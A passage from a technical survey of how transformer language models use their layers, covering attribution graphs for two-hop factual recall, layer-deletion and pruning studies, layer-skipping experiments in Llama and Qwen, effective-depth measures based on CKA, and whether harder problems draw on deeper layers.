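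The form in which a model stores the bridge may also matter. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes failures with newly trained facts to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second lookup needs an entity to use as input. When the researchers stored facts in the input form, the model combined them more often than facts it already knew. More layers might not fix this kind of mismatch.

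### An attribution graph for the Dallas question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the Dallas question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace the intermediate steps, so they trained a replacement for the MLPs, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

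Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, write the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l$ as

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \leq l} W_{k \to l}\, f_k$$

where $f_k$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$. This design is called a cross-layer transcoder. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with $k = l$.

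For each prompt, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, and fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, equal to the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges between features, from the input tokens up to the output logits. The researchers remove weak edges and group similar features by hand.

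In the graph for the Dallas question, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. The two branches jointly promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct edge from "Dallas" to the features for saying "Austin", which bypasses the "Texas" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

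The researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

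The swap is good evidence that the model can use the state to choose the capital. It doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer, since a strong enough push towards California could override the shortcut's effect. Lindsey and colleagues also picked this example from their successes. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

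### Path length and layer number

The number of edges between the input and the answer in such a graph seems to measure depth. To calculate the average path length, Ameisen and colleagues scale the absolute strengths of each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path and weight the path's length by the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features for saying "Austin" get 60% of their input from "Texas", 30% from the features for saying a capital, and 10% directly from "Dallas". The paths, counted from the input token to the logit, are:

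| Path | Edges | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" token → Dallas → Texas → say "Austin" → logit | 4 | 0.6 |
| "capital" token → capital → say a capital → say "Austin" → logit | 4 | 0.3 |
| "Dallas" token → Dallas → say "Austin" → logit | 3 | 0.1 |

The average is 3.9 steps whether the "Texas" features are in layer 6 or layer 20, because an edge counts as one step however many layers it crosses. Layer numbers show where the features are. In tests that included the Dallas and Oakland prompts, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that features which carried over when the entity changed had a mean layer of 6.3, while features that promote a particular output word had a mean layer of 16.4. A single edge can cross the roughly ten layers between these means.

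A path in the graph can also be shorter or longer than the computation's serial depth. The induction head needs two dependent attention steps, but with the attention weights fixed, the graph for a repeated name like "Aunt Sally" shows only a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. Other paths are longer because several of their steps repeat one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven with per-layer transcoders, consisting entirely of Copenhagen features that each activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1.

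This merging is one reason why the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. An early cross-layer feature can write directly to many later layers, so the graph needs no new feature at each of them. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can also remove a real step from the graph. If the "Dallas" features in the invented example learned to write everything that "Texas" contributes to "Austin", the path through Texas would lose an edge and the average would fall to 3.3, without any change in the model.

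*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a two-layer network built by hand. The first layer computes whether inputs $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ, and the second computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final result, whereas the network can't compute that result without the second layer's only neuron.

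The training penalty on active features encourages such solutions. For a given activation, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, whereas two separate features that each write to one layer would have a total of 2. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in layers 0 and 1 made nearly all the contribution to the top prediction when the graphs used a cross-layer transcoder, but the contribution accumulated steadily over the layers when they used per-layer transcoders. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

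Because of the bias towards short paths, the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph could be an artefact that hides an intermediate step. The route through Texas appeared despite this bias, and the swap experiment supports it independently.

### Memorised pairs, parallel recall and different positions

Changing only the bridge tests whether the model is reasoning in two steps or recalling a memorised pair. If it has stored "Dallas, Austin", replacing Texas with California should not change the answer. If it uses the state, the answer should become Sacramento.

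The swap doesn't rule out parallel recall, in which the model gathers plausible answers from the question's wording while still identifying the state, then uses the state to choose among them. Sacramento may already be one of those candidates. The Dallas graph has some of this structure, since the branch for saying a capital doesn't depend on Texas. Testing for parallel recall requires intervening at the end of the question in early layers, before the bridge could have reached that position. To locate the steps, researchers can copy activations from another prompt one layer and token at a time and see where the copied activation starts and stops controlling the answer.

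In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran the swap and the copying experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. At the city's name, the state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median layer of 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. Swapping the state at that position in layer 21, along the Jacobian lens's directions, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, while random changes never did.

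When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the internal state at the "Dallas" token with the one from the Oakland prompt, the answer changed if they did this at layer 24 or earlier, but not at layer 25 or later. Replacing the last token's internal state showed the opposite pattern. "Texas" was also readable at the last token from layer 23, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from "Texas" at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. Alternatively, swapping along these directions may change only which state name the model is about to say, and not the other information about the state stored at the last token.

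For cities outside the United States, the lens showed the capital no later than the country at the last token in 77% of cases, which suggested that the model had memorised the city and its capital as a pair. But swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers, so the order of words at the last token was poor evidence that the model skipped the country. The swap isn't conclusive either, because it added the new country at four times the strength of the old one and could have overridden a memorised shortcut.

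Models trained specifically on multi-hop tasks tend to take the steps in order. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used probes, along with interventions that change the entity at one hop and keep the others, and found that the models look up the bridge entities layer by layer. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) studied small transformers that receive the facts in the prompt. After an initial layer that copies information between positions, these models take one hop per layer, so $k$ hops need $k+1$ layers. A different mechanism would need fewer layers, but the models tended not to learn it, so the order they follow results partly from training and is not required by the task.

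In ordinary pretrained models, the order can look reversed on longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge was readable at the subject from layer 5.6. They found no inversion on two-hop questions, where the bridge was readable from layer 4.6 on average and the answer from layer 10.1.

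Liu and colleagues attribute the inversion to parallel recall, and they tested whether the early information affects the answer. They ran each question with noise on the subject and copied the resulting states into a normal run. In GPT-J, copying states at the last few tokens in early layers lowered the answer's probability more than copying them at the subject. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, copying them at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than copying them at the subject. GPT-J therefore seems to rely partly on information that reaches the end of the question before the model could have worked through every hop.

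For Llama, the early readout is weaker evidence against ordered steps. Liu and colleagues kept only questions where the model also got each individual fact right, but this doesn't exclude lucky guesses based on the wording. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's official language could make "English" readable before the model has identified the country. The model might still take the hops in order and arrive at "English" again. Researchers could test for this by changing a bridge so that the correct answer changes too, then checking whether the model's final answer changes to match or stays the same as the early readout.

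## Whether the second half of the layers does new work

Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues confirmed that deeper models score higher on benchmarks, even when controlling for the width of the stream and of the MLPs. More layers should let a model chain more lookups in a single pass, as when it has to find Texas before it can look up Austin, but the researchers doubted that deeper models use the extra layers this way. A deep model might instead do the same work as a shallow one in smaller steps, with the second half of its layers only adjusting a prediction that the first half has largely settled.

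### Networks that survive the loss of layers

This doubt predates large language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image-recognition networks in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, as in a transformer. They treated such a network as a collection of paths, like those in the simplified transformer of Ferrando and colleagues. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out, so a typical path passes through about half of the layers. But when a 110-layer network was trained, most of the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes, came from shorter paths of 10 to 34 layers.

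These networks also kept working when a layer was deleted, unlike networks without the additive connections. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining. But all the models broke when they lost their first layer, and the Pythia models also broke when their last two layers were swapped.

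In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting a layer. After a swap, the layer that now runs first no longer receives its neighbour's output, so most middle layers apparently don't need the output of the layer just before them. They may still need the output of earlier layers. Wang found a median distance of five layers between strongly connected heads in GPT-2 small, and swapping two neighbouring layers leaves most such pairs of heads in the right order.

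Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers, reordered them or ran them in parallel. The models still worked on some kinds of problem, with some loss of accuracy. They found that the middle layers were surprisingly uniform and differed from the lowest and final layers.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the direction of the stream before and after it, at the last token of a text:

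$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the block leaves the direction unchanged and 0.5 if the two vectors are perpendicular. They removed the block with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer. Then they repaired some of the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text.

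Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat until a model had lost a certain share of its layers, and then fell to the level of guessing. That share was 45% to 55% for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose about 40 of its 80 layers with little change in accuracy.

After fine-tuning, next-token prediction error rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, without the flat stretch seen in MMLU accuracy. MMLU accuracy depends only on which of four options gets the highest probability, so a model's probabilities can get worse for some time before its accuracy falls.

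### The exception for mathematics

Removing any number of layers made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the shallow layers store knowledge while the deeper ones are needed for reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that the model writes out its working on GSM8K, so small errors have many chances to spoil the answer. To test this, the researchers had the model reason in writing on MMLU too, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one wrong digit can ruin a calculation, while a badly chosen word in a written argument may not change the answer to a history question.

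The immediate drop also depends on which layers are removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) chose layers by their measured effect on accuracy instead of by similarity. GSM8K accuracy then fell very little after two layers were removed, and HellaSwag accuracy held up after several were. A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream can still make a small change that a calculation depends on, and the similarity measure can't distinguish it from a layer the task doesn't need. GSM8K is still an exception, since two layers are far fewer than the 40 that Llama 2 70B could lose with little effect on its MMLU accuracy.

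### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues suggest that layers at different depths do different kinds of work. They propose four stages, based on deleting layers and on other measurements in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Joins pieces of words and names | Heads attend more to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer breaks the model |
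| Feature engineering, up to about the middle | Builds features of the context | Probes improve and patching has larger effects, but lens predictions hardly move |
| Prediction ensembling, from about the middle | Turns features into next-token predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

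"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to the prediction of the next token, so a deletion removes only some of the contributions. Lad and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used a group of promoting or suppressing neurons did better than every probe that used a single neuron.

The stages are averages over many tokens. Their boundaries are fuzzy, and a single layer can be part of more than one stage. The dividing line at the middle also depends partly on the logit lens, which can miss a prediction that the model represents in other coordinates.

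*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression, "Guess-then-Refine". In early layers, the top-ranked tokens are mostly frequent ones, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. The evidence for this replacement is stronger than the evidence for early guessing, because a lens biased towards common tokens would rank them highly in early layers even if the model had made no guesses.

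### Skipping layers in Llama

Csordás and colleagues measured how later layers respond to deleting an earlier one, because scoring only the output doesn't reveal whether later layers were building on the deleted layer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They chose math problems because earlier studies had found models most sensitive to missing layers in mathematics.

They first compared the length of the vector each layer writes with the length of the stream it writes to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected as the stream accumulates writes. If every layer wrote a vector of length 1 and all these vectors were perpendicular, the stream would have length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers, and the next write would add about 16% of that length after 40 layers and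 11% near layer 80. But this decline is gradual, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the sudden drop.

The direction of the writes changed at the same place. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's write and the stream. It was negative for much of the first half, which they interpret as erasing existing features, and turned positive in the middle, which they interpret as strengthening them. But a write with positive similarity can still add new content. At a similarity of 0.3, for example, 91% of the write's squared length is perpendicular to the stream.

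The skipping experiment is more informative. The researchers ran a prompt normally, then ran it again without layer $s$, and compared what each later layer $l$ wrote in the two runs:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

The bars mark the run with the missing layer. A value of 0 means layer $l$ wrote the same thing in both runs, and a value of 1 means its write changed by as much as its own length. The measurement uses the maximum over tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only rarely would still show up.

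Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream, but skipping one in the second half had little effect. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the output probabilities. The late layers seem to contribute separately to the prediction, without relying much on one another. If so, the longest chain of dependent steps in this model is much shorter than its 80 layers.

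In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the late layers don't compute intermediate results for later tokens to reuse. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since its output began to approach the final prediction at about the layer where the influence on later tokens faded.

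Part of the fading comes from the architecture, because a write in layer 78 has almost no layers left in which a later token could read it. But this can't explain a sudden change near the middle, because later tokens could still read a write from layer 45 in the 35 layers above it.

The experiment also kept the text fixed, so the small effect it found on future tokens includes only what passes through the internal states. It did not measure how the late layers influence which tokens a model writes.

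The results were much the same in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The contrast between the halves was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Unlike Llama's, the early layers of Qwen 3 32B seemed to work on each token almost separately, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. Its late layers still had little effect on future predictions.

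### Matching a small model to a large one

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B to find out what a model does with additional layers. The two models share a tokenizer, so they split text into the same tokens. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the large model's stream from the small one's. They measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true vector.

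In the Qwen models, layers of a smaller model best predicted layers at the same relative depth in a larger one, as would be expected if the larger model spread the same work over more layers. For example, layer 10 of a 20-layer model would best predict layer 20 of a 40-layer model. If the larger model instead did the same work in its first 20 layers and something new in the rest, layer 10 would best predict layer 10, and the smaller model would predict the top 20 layers badly. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that the fraction of its depth that a model uses, by the paper's measures, stays about the same as models grow.

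Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely to be a stretched version of the smaller one than to perform new kinds of computation. The maps are better evidence for stretching than for the absence of new computation, because they could miss a small result that matters. A result that takes up 1% of the stream's squared length could decide the answer, yet missing it completely would add only about 0.1 to the relative error.

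The match at the two ends of the diagonal is also partly guaranteed, because both models start from the same tokens and finish with predictions for the same text. Their first states should therefore resemble each other, and so should their last. If each model's states change gradually in between, layers at equal relative depths could match best even where the models compute different things.

The maps justify using relative depth as a first guess when moving between sizes of a similar model. A researcher who finds something in layer 10 of a 20-layer model should look around layer 20 of a 40-layer model before trying layer 10. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, and the guess can fail even within a family. For example, Qwen 3 32B does not combine tokens at about the same relative depth as the 14B version. There is even less reason to rely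 on relative depth across families, since the middle layers of BERT and Pythia differ so much.

### The effective depth of a model whose layers all differ

Several papers try to summarise in one number how many layers a model really uses. Such a number is hard to interpret without knowing its value for a model that uses all of them. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derive that value for a measure based on how similar the layers' states are. They calculate the measure in four steps:

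1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens. At each layer, average the stream over a passage's tokens, which gives one vector per passage. Stack these vectors into a matrix $H_\ell$ and subtract the mean of each column.
2. Compare every pair of layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\|H_j^\top H_i\|_F^2}{\|H_i^\top H_i\|_F\,\|H_j^\top H_j\|_F}$$

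3. Average the CKA values of all pairs that are $k$ layers apart, to get $r_k$.
4. Combine the averages for a model with $L$ layers:

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,r_k}$$

In step 2, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer's vectors are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two layers are uncorrelated across passages.

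In the last formula, $(L-k)\,r_k$ is the sum of the CKA values for the $L-k$ pairs of layers at distance $k$. The denominator is therefore the sum of all entries in the $L \times L$ table of CKA values, including the diagonal, and effective depth is 1 divided by the mean entry. Effective depth is $L$ if all layers are unrelated, because the mean is then $1/L$, and it is 1 if all layers are alike.

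Now suppose that every layer writes something entirely new. The writes of different layers are uncorrelated, and each varies across passages with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Leaving out the embedding, the stream after $i$ layers then has covariance $i\Sigma$. The stream after $j$ layers, with $j > i$, contains those same $i$ writes and some others, so the covariance between the two streams is also $i\Sigma$. This gives

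$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i, H_j) = \frac{\|i\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|i\Sigma\|_F\,\|j\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{i}{j}$$

For four layers, the table of similarities is:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Layer 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Layer 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Layer 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The entries add up to 10, so their mean is 10/16 and the effective depth is 1.6, although none of the four layers repeated another. For $L$ layers the entries add up to $L(L+1)/2$, and therefore

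$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is below 2 however many layers there are. With 32 layers it is 1.94, or 6% of the layer count, and with 80 it is 1.98, or 2.5%. The states are alike because each one contains everything written before it. Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, including these five:

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Share of layer count | Value if all writes were distinct |
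| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 1.23 | 20.5% | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 4.6% | 1.94 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 1.18 | 2.9% | 1.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 4.8% | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 2.1% | 1.97 |

A model without any repetition would reach only 6%, so Llama's 4.6% doesn't mean that it uses just one and a half of its 32 layers. The share also makes deep models look wasteful just because they are deep. Qwen3.5 27B has a tenth of Pythia 70M's share, even though its effective depth is slightly higher.

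The small share also appears in untrained networks, so it has little to do with what a model has learned. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with versions that had random weights, and the shares differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a share of 4.6% after training and 3.5% with random weights. They also trained small 12-layer models that kept only part of the stream at each step. The share stayed at about 9% when the models kept 75% of the stream and rose to 27% when they kept 25%. But the models that kept 25% failed to learn, so a higher effective depth doesn't by itself show that a model uses its layers better.

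### What the remaining gap means

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the reference value $2L/(L+1)$, by about 21% to 44%. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, has some tokens with very long vectors, which dominate the average over a passage. When the researchers scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, all sixteen models fell below the reference value.

This gap is the part of the measurement that could reveal repetition, so Gahtan and colleagues calculated two more references that match each model more closely. The first uses the write sizes measured in that model instead of equal writes, and the second also includes the starting state that all later states share. All sixteen models were still 17% to 77% below these references, so unequal writes and the shared starting state don't explain the gap.

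Then they added the measured similarity between different layers' writes. This reversed the result, putting every model 3% to 89% above its reference. So the gap comes largely from correlation between the writes, but the models' states are more varied than this correlation alone would predict.

Two layers' writes can be correlated without being the same. CKA ignores rotations, so it counts two layers that write in perpendicular directions as similar if their writes vary in the same way from passage to passage. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that most layers' writes are nearly perpendicular. For example, one layer might write that a passage is about chemistry, and a later layer might use that information to make the names of elements more likely. Their writes would be correlated because the second layer built on the first. Averaging over tokens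 probably also makes the comparison more sensitive to what a whole passage has in common, such as its topic, than to a calculation at a single token.

### Redundant, refining or robust to removal

How well a model tolerates losing layers depends on how many are removed and how the remaining model is tested. Perplexity without fine-tuning is a much stricter test than MMLU accuracy after fine-tuning. Gahtan and colleagues used the stricter test on eight models, skipping first the layers that changed the residual stream's direction least. With four layers skipped, none of the models stayed within 10% of its original perplexity. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two of its 32 layers skipped, and to 56.1 with eight skipped.

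Removing a layer can also do little harm even if the layer isn't redundant. Suppose 40 layers each supply an independent, equally noisy estimate of a logit, and the model averages them. Losing one estimate raises the expected squared error by 2.6%, while losing 20 doubles it. Each layer looks dispensable in a test that removes one at a time, but no layer duplicates another. Later layers may also compensate for a deleted layer, which can make it look dispensable too.

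*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) calls this arrangement ensemble averaging. The paper distinguishes it from smooth refinement, in which the layers take small steps along a path, and from compositional assembly, in which they build increasingly abstract results out of earlier ones. It concludes from the hidden states of language models that most layers are not doing compositional assembly. Either averaging or refinement would explain why additional layers keep helping, but by less and less.

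To call two layers redundant, one would want evidence that removing either one hurts performance only a little and removing both hurts it much more. Similar states don't establish this, because the residual stream carries old content forward whatever a layer does. *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that a layer's output can be partly redundant even though its computation is informative.

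Of the three descriptions, "refining" best fits the second half of Llama 3.1. The late layers matter for the current prediction, but they rely little on one another and pass little on to later tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter version, Csordás and colleagues also replaced single tokens' states with an average state. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer when done in the first half of the layers but had little effect after that, so the model had apparently collected the information for its answer by then.

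In other models, this gathering of information continues past the middle layers. State swaps by Zahedi and colleagues imply that the last token in Gemma-3-4B was still receiving information about Dallas after layer 24 of 34.

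## Whether harder problems use more layers

On average, the second half of Llama 3.1's layers mostly refines the current prediction, but these layers might do more on hard questions than on easy ones. Every layer runs on every prompt, but the early layers might be enough to compute the answer to an easy question, while a hard question might need late layers that build on intermediate results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have reached different conclusions about whether ordinary models use their depth adaptively.

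### What theory predicts

A fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) work out how much a given number of layers can do on two kinds of problem. One is recognising a regular language, which amounts to tracking a state while reading a string, such as which of five cups hides a ball after a list of swaps. The other is graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path links two points in a network.

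A transformer can combine the swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time as a person would. Just as eight numbers can be added in three rounds, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for any regular language on strings of up to $n$ symbols, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which follow only if the logarithm isn't rounded up.) For networks of $n$ points, $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers are enough if the transformer has sufficient blank tokens to work on, so 32 layers can handle 128 points.

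They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. At each position, the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The longest sequence a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy doubled for about every 4.8 layers added. On the fitted line, this length is about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from added depth on the same task, for transformers with one to eight layers.

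Multi-hop questions may need few extra layers, but the evidence is mixed. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow a chain of $k$ lookups within its prompt using $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is three layers for two hops and five for ten. However, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* finds that models trained on questions with two to four hops needed linearly more layers and exponentially more training data as the number of hops increased.

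This may be because a model given the whole chain in the prompt can join the middle links before it knows where the chain starts. If it has to recall each fact from its weights, it usually can't look up the next fact until it has identified the entity that fact is about. Going from two hops to ten could therefore take as few as two more layers when the chain is in the prompt, and eight or more when the facts have to be recalled.

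All of this concerns which problems a network can solve at all, so it doesn't show that a deep network solves easy problems in fewer layers. An 80-layer model may have enough layers to answer both a two-hop and a ten-hop question, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for finishing the two-hop question early, because the output comes after layer 80 either way.

A problem can also be hard without needing a long chain of steps. A question about an obscure fact, for example, may be very hard but need only one lookup. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only when the information found in one layer changes what the next layer should look up.

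### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues looked for adaptive depth use with a measure they call the depth score. It builds on the version of their layer-skipping experiment that measures effects on later tokens, with the dividing point placed in the answer. The importance $e_l$ of layer $l$ is the average change in the later layers' writes when the model skips it. (A second version uses the change in the output probabilities.) The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

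$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Suppose layers 1 to 4 have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The depth score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2.0. If a harder question raised the last two importances to 3 each, the score would rise to about 2.4. If it instead doubled all four original importances, the score would stay at 2.0, because the score depends on how importance is distributed across the layers, not on the total.

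The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and across questions with different numbers of hops from the MQuAKE dataset. This result came from 20 random examples per level and held for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and three Qwen 3 models.

With 20 examples per level, the test could miss a small shift. A more serious limitation is that the score counts only effects on later tokens. The late layers of these models have little influence on later tokens, so they could compute much more for the current token without noticeably changing the score. The flat result is evidence that harder problems don't make the late layers compute more results that affect later tokens, but it is weaker evidence about the layers involved in choosing a single token.

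### Residual erasure and integrated gradients

Csordás and colleagues also examined individual prompts to find the last layer at which each token matters. In one experiment, called residual erasure, they replaced a single token's state at a given layer with an average one and measured the largest change in the output probabilities among the answer tokens. If erasing a token's state at layer 50 changes nothing, the output no longer depends on that state after layer 50.

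Integrated gradients estimate something similar without replacing the state outright. For an output $F$, a state $x$ and a neutral baseline $x'$, the amount credited to entry $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the entry's influence on the output as the whole state moves gradually from the baseline to its real value.

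If a model worked through a sum like 5 + 7 + 3 + 2 from left to right, the last number should matter until a later layer than the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in the arithmetic problem instead stayed important for equally long, and erasure had little effect after the first half of the layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than Llama, but the number of layers did not depend on how late in the calculation a token appeared.

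Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't compose intermediate results. The evidence counts against working from left to right, but it doesn't rule out adding the numbers in pairs. A model that did this would compute 5 + 7 and 3 + 2 in the same layer and add the two sums in a later one, so all four numbers would stop mattering at the same depth. The methods also track only how long the model needs a token's own state. Once the last position has collected the numbers, the model can go on combining them there while the original states no longer matter.

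Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic, however, used later layers for later steps of a calculation. They used more of their layers when they were trained to predict only the answers, rather than both the questions and the answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect on how it used its layers, except at the last one or two tokens before the answer. The from-scratch results rest on four examples that the researchers inspected by hand, but they suggest that a transformer doesn't have to use the same depth for every problem.

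### Three cut-offs for the same model

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* compared three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, the common-sense test, GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and AIME24, a high-school mathematics competition. It defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between a layer's write and the stream changes from negative to positive;
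- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half of its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives the resulting layers for five of the twelve models, in the order HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24.

| Model (layers) | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
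| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (28) | 17, 16, 17 | 20, 1, 24 | 23, 23, 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28) | 16, 11, 16 | 23, 23, 23 | 24, 24, 24 |
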